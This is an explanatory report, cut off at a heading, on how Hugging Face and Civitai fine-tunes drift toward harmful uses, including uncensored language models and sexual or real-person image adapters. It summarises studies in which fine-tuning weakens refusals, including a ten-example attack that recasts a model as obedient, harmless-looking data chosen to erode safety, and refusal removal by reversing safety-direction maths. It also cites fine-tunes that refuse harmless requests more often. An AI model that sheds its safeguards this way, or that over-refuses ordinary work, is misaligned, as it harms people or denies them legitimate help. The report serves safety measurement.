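# How third-party fine-tuning ecosystems drift toward harmful specialisations

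## How fine-tuned models are made, shared and counted

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on new data, for a narrower purpose. It usually starts from a *base model*, which a developer such as Meta, Alibaba or Stability AI has released for anyone to download. People who adapt a base model often post the result, a *fine-tune*, on a *hub*, a website where users upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest hub and hosts models of every kind. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, focuses on image generation. Hugging Face stores each model's files and description in a folder called a *repository*. It held 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million by August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026).

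Much of this is ordinary hobby or professional work. But people also publish models built to produce sexual images of a named woman, language models that refuse no requests, and models marketed for breaking into computers. How far such models spread depends partly on how much they cost to make, and a technique based on a short piece of matrix algebra has made them cheap.

### Adapters, merges and copies

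The older way to fine-tune a model is to update all of its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who trains an image model further on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The drawback is that the new model is as big as the old one. A single copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). A hundred specialised versions would fill 35 terabytes.

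Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the person doing the training picks, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the two can be added, although far fewer numbers went into it. At the start A holds random values and B holds zeros. BA is therefore zero, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins to change A and B.

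*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4,096 as its example. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A contain 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. At rank 64, the share would be about 3%.

A correction of rank 16 makes this saving but can express only fairly simple changes. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that simple changes are enough to adapt a model to a new task, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices 12,288 wide, and across four language models LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

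People therefore often share only B and A, in a small file called a *LoRA adapter*. In one GPT-3 set-up, Hu and colleagues cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions then took 354 gigabytes in total, because they all used the same base model. Training also needs less memory. For image models, Hawkins and colleagues found that as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough for training.

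Users can also combine adapters. Because each adapter is added to W, a user can load one for a drawing style and another for a character, and adjust the strength of each. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes adapters as "pluggable" and reviews methods for mixing them. Combining favours specialised adapters, since ten characters and ten styles take twenty training runs and give a hundred pairings, though adapters from different makers can interfere with one another. It also complicates moderation. An adapter that reproduces someone's face may look innocuous, and so may one that produces nudity, but a user who loads both can make an abusive image that neither uploader advertised.

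A *merge* combines whole models into one new set of weights, without new data or further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, explain that the mainstream methods all approximately compute a weighted sum of the parents' weights. For example, each weight in the new model might be 0.6 times the matching weight in one parent plus 0.4 times that in the other.

A *repackaged copy* is an existing model that someone has converted to another file format or stored with lower-precision weights (quantisation) so that it runs on an ordinary computer. A full-precision download of a language model with seven billion weights is roughly 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a 4.4-gigabyte compressed copy of one such model, Mistral-7B. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical direction, the copy's weights scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape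 scored 0.003. For most purposes the copy is the same model, but it gets its own entry on the hub.

Model counts from different sites can measure different things. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) mapped part of Hugging Face and found that quantised copies were very common among language models but rare among image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 94% of the assets it catalogued on Civitai were adapters and only about 4% were standalone models. A count of a thousand models can therefore mean a thousand separately trained adapters on one site and a much smaller number of models, each copied many times, on another.

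According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders can name the base model in the description file, and the site then labels the upload as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these labels to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, and thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantised copies. But naming a base model is optional, nobody verifies the entry, and more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. The weights are better evidence of parentage. In a small test, a tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir picked the right parent in all 13 cases. Until someone runs such a tool across the whole site, counts of a base model's harmful descendants that rely on labels will probably be too low.

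### What a hub does

Social media moderators mostly deal with finished items, such as pictures or posts, whereas a model is what Wagner and Cetinic call "a tool for generating limitless derivative content". Once someone has downloaded a model, the hub cannot see what they generate with it or take the file back. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, add that the same file can serve both a researcher who studies hate speech and a person who wants to spread it. Moderators can recognise an abusive photograph on sight, but they have to infer a model's purpose from its name, description and sample outputs, or run it.

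It helps to separate the jobs that a hub may take on:

- **Hosting:** storing the files and serving them to whoever asks.
- **Search and ranking:** tags, filters and "trending" lists that decide which models a visitor sees first.
- **Running models:** letting visitors use a model on the hub's own computers. On Hugging Face they often do so through a Space, a web page that runs a model in the browser; Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* counts 1.5 million of them.
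- **Paying creators:** in money or in site credits.
- **Moderating:** writing rules about what people may upload, and removing what breaks them.

Few sites do all five. In Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 survey, Kaggle, a Google-owned site, hosted models but did not let visitors run them. Hugging Face ran models but had no tools for paying their makers. PixAI, an image site, paid makers in platform credits, and Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system, offered hosting with no content policy.

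A hub can also disable some ways of using a model while keeping its files available for download. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on a dataset of over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested leaving the file online with more disclaimers but disabling one-click deployment and the page where visitors could try the model. People with some technical skill would still have been able to use it, but most others would not. Staff later blocked access altogether.

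Hugging Face grew out of research software, while Civitai is closer to a social network for image-making. Companies, universities and hobbyists all publish on Hugging Face, where text generation is the most common task, and the company charges for computing hardware and easier deployment. Wagner and Cetinic collected metadata from Civitai for about 231,000 models and more than 40 million images that users had posted. The image records can include the models and adapters used to make each picture, so a popular picture can lead other users to those files. Civitai also lets users post a *bounty*, a public request with a reward. An adapter maker can therefore see what people want and earn the reward for supplying it without leaving the site.

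### Harmful specialisation and drift

A *harmful specialisation* is a fine-tune whose stated or evident purpose is a harmful use. An adapter with a real person's name and sexual tags qualifies. A general image model that somebody misuses does not, and neither does a model for drawing nude fictional adults, which hubs would label NSFW ("not safe for work").

Researchers who sort thousands of models usually have to judge each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders can disguise harmful models with innocent names, and harmless models can also look harmful. When Laufer and colleagues listed the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the top one had "nsfw" in its name, but it is a detector, probably used to filter out explicit images. A careless keyword search would have misclassified it as the site's most downloaded harmful model.

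*Drift* is a rise over time in the share of a hub's models, downloads or requests that serve a harmful use. Laufer and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any trait that shifts in one direction down a family tree. They found licences drifting from restrictive towards permissive and language support drifting towards English only, with no ill intent involved. Harmful drift need not involve a plan either. It is a change in proportions, and for that reason a raw count cannot establish it. Consider an invented hub:

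| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the hub | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmful models | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (2.5%) |
| Downloads during the year | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Downloads of harmful models | 50,000 (5%) | 400,000 (10%) |

The number of harmful models doubled. Their share of all models halved, so the hub drifted away from harm by that measure, but it drifted towards harm when measured by their share of downloads, which doubled. People could therefore quote accurate figures from this table and reach opposite conclusions. Shares can also change without any new uploads. For example, if the hub had lost 5,000 harmless models in Year 1, the harmful share would have risen from 5% to 10%.

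Uploads show what makers supply, and much of the supply goes nearly unused. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, Hugging Face (2026) reports. At the other end, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. These were the models that had made the weekly top 200 at some point between June 2020 and August 2025. (The company's own report credits the same 49.6% to just 200 models, which looks like a slip in restating that sample.)

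Download counts are a closer measure of use, but still an imprecise one. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only retrieve information about a file without downloading it. Automated tests can also inflate a model's apparent popularity. One widely used program for running language models downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers' automatic tests run. Outside researchers see only the public counts, but Longpre and colleagues had access to the company's internal logs. They counted one download per user per day and, for many of their analyses, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Even with these adjustments, they call download figures "at best proxies for real usage".

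Requests, such as bounties, show what people want but cannot find or make themselves. One person may post dozens, and many may go unanswered. Harm is a fourth quantity, and no hub records it. Download counts do not measure it, because an adapter downloaded once can produce pictures of a schoolgirl that reach everyone in her year, while one downloaded ten thousand times may sit unused on most of the disks that hold it. Most of the available evidence concerns uploads and downloads, so it describes the supply and spread of harmful tools much better than it describes injury to people.

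### Demand, rewards and displacement

Drift can come about by at least three routes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that makers respond to demand by producing the kinds of models people request and download. If this is right, requests and downloads per harmful model should rise before uploads do. If a hub deletes files under these conditions, new ones will keep arriving.

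Rewards can produce drift even when makers have no interest in the harmful use. If a hub pays by popularity and sexual models of celebrities are popular, a maker who wants the income, or just a place on the trending list, has a reason to switch to making them. Ranking can add to the effect, because a model near the top of the page gets more downloads, which can keep it there. If uploads shift when the pay or the ranking formula changes but requests stay the same, that suggests rewards are driving the drift. Hubs have more control over this route than over any other, because they write the formula.

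Displacement occurs when a strict site bans a category of model and makers move their files to a laxer one, which is easy when the files are small. Say the strict site deletes 1,000 harmful models, and 600 of them reappear on a second hub that previously had 400 harmful models among 20,000. The second hub's harmful share rises from 2% to nearly 5%, although nobody has made a new model and the total number of harmful models across both sites has fallen by 400. An observer who looked at only one site would misjudge the ban, seeing complete success on the first or a crisis on the second. Judging the ban requires counting harmful models on both sites, before and after, and checking how many people followed the files to the second site.

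## Fine-tunes across Hugging Face as a whole

Fine-tunes differ from their base models in fairly predictable ways, even when nobody intends harm. A rise in harmful fine-tunes has to be compared with changes across all kinds of models on Hugging Face, which may account for some of it.

### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models, comparing fine-tunes with their parents on traits listed on each model's page, such as the licence, the languages and the length of the description. For each pair of licences, A and B, they counted how often a parent with A had a child with B, and how often the reverse occurred. If uploaders swapped licences at random, the two counts would be about equal.

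The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences in which 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Most of the licences that companies wrote for their own models, such as Google's for Gemma and Meta's for Llama, come early in that order, while standard open-source licences, which allow nearly any use, come later.

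Company licences often restrict what people may do with a model. The Gemma licence in the study ruled out pornography and sexual chatbots, and anyone who passed on a modified version had to include the agreement. Yet when uploaders changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. The change may well breach Google's terms, but the next user sees a licence that permits almost everything. Programmers also drop restrictions when they build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the moves from model to application dropped restrictive clauses.

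Model cards also get shorter, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found that phrase only among fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that the training software also writes the card. Derivatives also list fewer languages, often only English. Some of this is a change in documentation, since a model trained further on English text may still answer in Chinese even if its page no longer mentions Chinese.

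Two fine-tunes of the same base model also tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the base. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so something must be pushing uploaders in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues suggest market demand and a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Shared tools are probably another important cause. If a popular training program fills in a short model card by default, thousands of people will publish short cards without deciding to. Harmful drift could also start with a default setting or a convenient tool.

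The study is a limited guide to harmful drift. It did not measure harmful purposes, and it relied on the parentage that uploaders had declared. It also compared generations in a single snapshot. A licence can be less common among child models than among their parents and still gain share on the hub over time, if companies release enough new base models under it.

### Who makes the derivatives and who downloads them

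Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Groups that mostly convert other people's models into convenient formats also grew. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. The download count on a developer's own page can therefore badly understate how many people use its model.

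Much less is known about the people who download. Huang (2026) put the hub's users at more than 18 million in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, his announcement of the deal. The sizes of the models they download give a hint about their hardware. In 2025 the average downloaded model had about 20 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, small enough for an ordinary laptop. A minority of users with powerful hardware raise the average.

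The choice of base model has also changed quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed the derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, leaving out repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. (Spam still distorted the figures for June 2024, despite the filter.)

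A rising share of harmful fine-tunes doesn't by itself show that a base model's developer is to blame. If makers of harmful fine-tunes had chosen base models in the same proportions as everyone else, Qwen's share of harmful fine-tunes would have risen from 1% to 69%, as its share of all fine-tunes did, without Qwen becoming any easier to misuse. A base model attracts unusual misuse only if its share of harmful derivatives is well above its share of all derivatives.

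### How common are models with their safeguards removed?

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories linked to the deliberate removal of language models' safeguards. That is equal to about 0.43%, or roughly one in 235, of the approximately 2.9 million models Hugging Face hosted in July 2026.

The two numbers do not match well. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026, whereas the total includes older models and four more months of uploads. The count also includes 8,164 repackaged copies and 178 datasets, which are not models at all. Other reasonable choices give somewhat different shares:

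| Repositories counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,360 | 2.9 million models, July 2026 | 0.43% |
| All 12,360 | 2.43 million models, January 2026 | 0.51% |
| All 12,360 | 1.87 million models added, net, from March 2024 to January 2026 | 0.66% |
| All 12,360 | About 1.3 million models with at least 200 downloads | 0.94% |
| 3,471 original uncensored models | 2.9 million models, July 2026 | 0.12% |

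The third row subtracts the 555,755 repositories that *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found on 18 March 2024. The fourth assumes that 45% of models still reach 200 downloads, as Longpre and colleagues found in 2025. It also assumes that every uncensored repository does, which is surely too generous. The figure in the last row is too low because the count excludes copies but the total includes them.

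All five shares are below 1%, so removing safeguards is a small part of what people do on Hugging Face. But the total includes speech recognisers, image classifiers and other models that never had refusals to remove, so the share among chat models must be higher. The count also depends on a keyword search followed by an automatic classifier, so it misses models whose makers describe them discreetly and may include some that are harmless. It also excludes sexual image models.

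The share of uploads also doesn't measure the share of use. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) provides a little evidence on downloads. In September 2024, an uncensored version of Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model had 1,257 monthly downloads, or 0.2% of the 627,494 for Meta's own. A version of Google's Gemma-2-2B with refusals removed had 1,187, or 0.3% of the 364,325 for Google's own. These percentages are about as small as the share of uploads, but they cover only two models in one month and leave out repackaged copies, which is how many people get their models.

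For some risks the share hardly matters, because a person who wants a model that will help with fraud needs only one and has 3,471 originals to choose from, however many other models the hub holds. But people also remove refusals to make a model write violent fiction or stop rejecting harmless questions, so not all of the 12,360 repositories are cases of harm. A single measurement of the share also can't show drift, which is a change over time.

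### Safety lost by accident

Some models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, even though nobody intended this. Late in training, developers teach chat models to refuse such requests. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights for another purpose, using data such as maths problems or customer-service replies that contains no examples of refusals.

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave harmful answers more often. Deliberate attacks had a larger effect, and just ten examples that recast the model as an obedient assistant sharply increased harmful answers.

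A year later Hawkins and colleagues repeated the Dolly test on six small models, using LoRA and hardware available through Google's online notebooks. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to measure how many answers were hateful.

| Model | Before the developer's chat training | Developer's chat version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
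| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models got worse. Hawkins and colleagues offered two possible explanations and left the choice between them to later work. The model may forget its safety training, in which case its rate should move back towards the first column. Or it may pick up the patterns of the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar rates. Their results fit the second explanation better. The chat versions ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, but after Dolly all six were between 5.8% and 8.8%, and Gemma-2B went well past its original 5.0%. Six models is a small sample, though, and other results fit forgetting better. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied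 with more harmful requests after training on school maths, sentiment labels or code. A school maths problem contains little that a model could imitate when asked for help with a crime.

Some harmless training examples also weaken a model's safety more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tend to be the worst. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes related work in which researchers selected harmless examples that the model represents internally much as it represents harmful ones. Training on those examples weakened the model's safety, though an uploader reading the data would have no reason to suspect them.

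A larger experiment suggests that the average loss of safety is modest. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 fine-tunes of four chat models on 330 harmful prompts. All the fine-tunes were trained on ordinary conversations. The share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Results varied widely, with Qwen tending to improve and Gemma to decline. Two methods that train an invisible prompt instead of correcting the weights did worse than LoRA. The experiment used four methods about equally, but LoRA made up 96% of the nearly 50,000 adapters whose settings the researchers collected from Hugging Face. The typical adapter there may therefore lose less safety than the experiment's average suggests, at least if its training data are as clean.

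Experiments that weaken models on purpose cannot establish how large the loss is in a typical upload. In *SafeTune*, for example, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built a library of repair tools. It includes a fixed fine-tuning recipe that produces chat models with a measured drop in refusals, so that researchers can compare repairs on the same weakened model.

The best evidence on that would come from published models. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a small group of them in *Safety Direction Adapter*. The derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version. That average includes Meta's own raw model, which never had the chat training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the mean loss for the remaining seven models is 3.1 points and the median 2.0. One model lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. The fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B lost no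 safety on average, but they became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so even these models are not a random sample of the hub.

Together, the results suggest that most models lose a few points or less, while a minority lose far more. Medical models show the same spread. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B did worse on every safety measure after medical training, including bias and handling of contradictions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical families Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the models they came from, while UltraMedical was consistently safer.

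A model's stated purpose is a weak guide to how likely it is to produce harmful text. Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular fine-tunes made by other people. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B produced hateful text 2.4% of the time, up from 1.1%, whereas a Gemma-2-2B model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.8%. Refusing requests and avoiding hateful text are separate safeguards, and a model can lose one and keep the other. None of the community models came with safety test results.

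The count of 12,360 would miss models that lost refusals by accident, because nothing in their names or descriptions shows the loss. If only 1% of the hub's models had lost a substantial part of their refusals this way, that would be 29,000 models, more than twice the count. Someone who wants help with an attack will look for a model whose maker removed its refusals on purpose, so accidental losses matter more to a clinic or a shop that installs a fine-tune and assumes it still refuses what the original refused.

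Such a buyer can test the model and may be able to repair it. Han and Takahashi compared a chat model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt, extracted a pattern associated with safe behaviour, and packaged it as a small adapter for other fine-tunes of the same base. The adapter raised the Llama models' safety score by about 8.5 points with no further training, which more than made up for the average loss. People also use the same mathematics in reverse to make models that stop refusing requests.

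## Sexual content and models of real people on Civitai

Civitai had about 10 million visitors a month by November 2023. Its public records show which models people upload, how often others download them and which images people post. Three research teams copied these records at different times. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,042 models and 2.7 million images up to 15 December 2023. Wagner and Cetinic analysed images from January 2023 to December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues, whose data also run to December 2024, focused on *real-person models*, which are fine-tunes made to depict one identifiable person.

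All of this data predates May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. After the announcement, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) updated their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, to note that the site would remove all 35,000 models they had studied.

### How much of the imagery is sexual

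Civitai rates posted pictures on a scale loosely based on American film ratings, from PG (safe for all ages) to XXX. Wagner and Cetinic count everything above PG as NSFW, so a PG-13 picture falls in the same group as hard pornography. By this measure, the NSFW share rose from 41% to 80% in two years.

| Month | Pictures rated PG | Pictures rated above PG | Share above PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 15,738 | 11,051 | 41% |
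| August 2023 | 183,191 | 151,302 | 45% |
| February 2024 | 359,471 | 567,173 | 61% |
| July 2024 | 664,022 | 2,854,555 | 81% |
| December 2024 | 1,134,109 | 4,405,664 | 80% |

The choice of starting month slightly exaggerates the rise, because the share had already reached 51% by February 2023. It stayed near half until late summer, climbed steeply until July 2024 and then levelled off. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) had already measured part of the climb, from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. The paper describes its cut-off as above PG-13, but its monthly percentages match those in the later series almost exactly, so both series probably include PG-13 pictures.

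Other measures give very different levels. Across 2023, 53% of pictures were rated above PG. Wei and colleagues, who covered nearly the same period, found NSFW tags on 72% of pictures, but they counted tags such as "breasts" and "sexy attire" as NSFW. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 27% of the users' written prompts in their study.

None of these figures measures abuse, because a pin-up of a cartoon character and a fake nude of a classmate both count as NSFW. Half the models are tagged "character" and about a third are tagged "anime", so much of the sexual material probably shows fictional characters.

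Wagner and Cetinic interpret the rise as a self-reinforcing process, in which sexual content becomes normal and so attracts more of it, but new arrivals could produce the same rise. Between February and July 2024, the monthly number of PG pictures grew by 85%, while the number above PG grew fivefold. Some of that growth may have come from people who moved to Civitai to avoid filters elsewhere, which would raise the site's NSFW share even if people made no more sexual pictures overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's software gave Civitai prompts an average NSFW score of 0.286, against 0.007 for prompts from Midjourney, a closed commercial service, and 0.005 for prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord chat server. Wagner and Cetinic report only monthly totals, but the image records include usernames, so a researcher could check whether established users changed their habits or newcomers brought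 different ones.

Another possible explanation is that Civitai changed how it rated pictures. The site relies on Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and some manual review, and Wagner and Cetinic cite evidence that such classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men. They also used software to estimate the age and gender of the people shown in a 0.1% sample of the pictures. It found about six women for every man, and that ratio changed little after mid-2023. In October 2023, 64% of the women and 32% of the men appeared in pictures rated above PG. By December 2024 the figures were 86% and 75%. The October sample contained only about 40 men, so the 32% is a rough figure. The rise for both sexes could reflect stricter ratings, more explicit pictures or both, and Wagner and Cetinic do not separate the two.

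### What people download

On 19 January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic listed the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai. Judging by their names, nearly half are meant to fix technical faults such as deformed hands or a lack of detail. These include the most popular adapter, EasyNegative, which had 594,253 downloads. Six others are openly sexual, and none of the 30 is named after a real person.

The sixth most downloaded adapter was Nudify XL: Better Bodies, with 363,060 downloads. To "nudify" usually means to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, and Wagner and Cetinic single the adapter out for that reason. Its subtitle and tags suggest a tool for drawing more convincing nude bodies. Users could apply it to invented figures or combine it with a real-person adapter, and the download count doesn't show which they did.

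The tag "woman" appears on 29% of all models. Of the models with that tag, 21% are also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man".

However, specialised models account for only a small part of the sexual imagery. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the pictures labelled NSFW came from models without that label. For about four in ten of those pictures, the user had given a general-purpose model a sexual prompt. If Civitai had deleted every model labelled NSFW in 2023, users could still have made most of the gallery's sexual pictures with the remaining models.

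### Community, tools and base models

Wagner and Cetinic attribute the sexualised output to the site's community, the training tools and the base models. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

They argue that makers who see that "girl" and "sexy" are popular tags have a reason to add them to make their models more visible, which makes the tags more common still. Civitai also let users vote for models to appear in its online generator and ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. But the site does not disclose how tags affect a model's visibility, so this feedback loop is a plausible guess.

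The evidence on starting models comes from a small experiment in which Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded standalone models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with identical settings. The women in the pictures were mostly nude, and the men mostly wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, from which most of the ten descend, showed a milder version of the same bias. This suggests that the models inherited the bias and their makers strengthened it, although the experiment used the same random starting point throughout, and the difference might be less stark over hundreds of pictures.

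Captioning tools matter because an image adapter learns from pictures paired with captions. If every training picture of a kimono has the word "kimono" in its caption, the adapter learns to connect the word with the garment, and a user can later ask for it or leave it out. Writing captions by hand takes a long time, so most makers use software that writes them automatically, and that software can only use words in its vocabulary.

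CLIP Interrogator, a popular captioning program, writes full sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary. Its main alternatives were trained on labels from Danbooru, an anime image board whose users have developed a very detailed sexual vocabulary and comparatively few words for nature or art history. Popular training programs include these taggers. Adapter files often retain their captions, so Wagner and Cetinic could see what the software had written. For one adapter trained on 108 pictures of a character, the tagger labelled all 108 "1girl", 62 "breasts" and 53 "weapon".

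Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning system for about 11,000. Of these, more than 70% matched Danbooru's vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator's. Even among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one term from Danbooru's "sex" category, 5.6% had "loli" or "shota", which usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors, and 2.1% had "rape".

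A single tag on a single training picture is enough to put a model in these groups, and the tagger may have been wrong. Where the training pictures were pornographic, the captions record what the maker had already chosen. Showing that the tagger itself pushes adapters towards sexual output would require training two adapters on the same pictures with different captioning software and comparing the results, which Wagner and Cetinic did not do. Their data do show that a vocabulary developed on one anime site has spread into thousands of models, including models of real people, mostly because it came with the software.

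### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check suggested that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. The 34,439 models collected had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were LoRA adapters.

The other two teams used different labels, and their results make it possible to follow the share over time:

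| Study | Date | Label used | Real-person models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Tags related to deepfakes | 20,490 | 23.5% |
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Civitai's real-person flag | 13,516 | 15.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 | 14.9% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai's "person of interest" flag | 33,804 | 14.6% |

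The last two percentages use Wagner and Cetinic's total of 231,252 models. The first row is too high because its tags include "realism" and "model", which fit many pictures that don't depict a particular person. The other rows are probably too low, since they can miss models whose makers avoided the label.

The number of real-person models on Civitai grew two and a half times in about 13 months, but the site grew slightly faster, and their share of all models stayed at about 15%. Measured by uploads, Civitai did not drift towards real-person models in 2024. This is evidence against a simple version of the normalisation argument, in which a more sexual site makes people readier to upload models of real women. The share of pictures rated above PG rose from 56% to 80% between December 2023 and December 2024, but the share of real-person models did not rise with it. People may still have used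 the existing models in more sexual ways, which the upload figures don't measure.

After the ban, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found far fewer real-person models: 935 across eight hubs, in data up to 31 May 2026. They searched for words that openly signal a forbidden use and then sorted the results with a language model, so they would have missed many models that the earlier teams found by tag. The drop from 34,439 to 935 therefore overstates the real decline by an unknown amount.

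### Stable Diffusion and Flux

Tags can be wrong, so Hawkins and colleagues also checked a smaller set of models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. Stable Diffusion is a family of open image models that dates from 2022, and Flux is another that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The team excluded copies of the base models and little-used models, such as those with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai. They judged the remaining 15,349 by name and description.

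| Models examined | Real-person models | Share of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai | 799 of 7,119 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux on Civitai | 1,085 of 3,072 | 35% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Flux on Hugging Face | 186 of 1,286 | 14.5% | 3.3% |

(Downloads are lifetime totals for Civitai and monthly totals for Hugging Face.)

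Flux models of real people on Civitai were downloaded almost as many times in under five months as the Stable Diffusion ones in the sample had been in total. By December 2024, models of real people made up 44% of new Flux adapters. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux marked a turning point because it produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt.

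The 44% may be inflated. The search found only models with "Flux" in their names, and a maker who offers models of the same actress for two base models has a good reason to include the word, while someone who uploads a watercolour style may not bother. The download threshold could also skew the figure, because a model uploaded in December had only weeks to reach 250 downloads. If celebrity models get there sooner than others, they will seem more common among recent uploads.

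Much of the change may have come from makers switching from Stable Diffusion to Flux, a better base model, perhaps to depict the same people. Real-person models still made up about 15% of the whole site in January 2025, so the figure does not mean that Flux enlarged the category by the same amount.

### Whom the models depict

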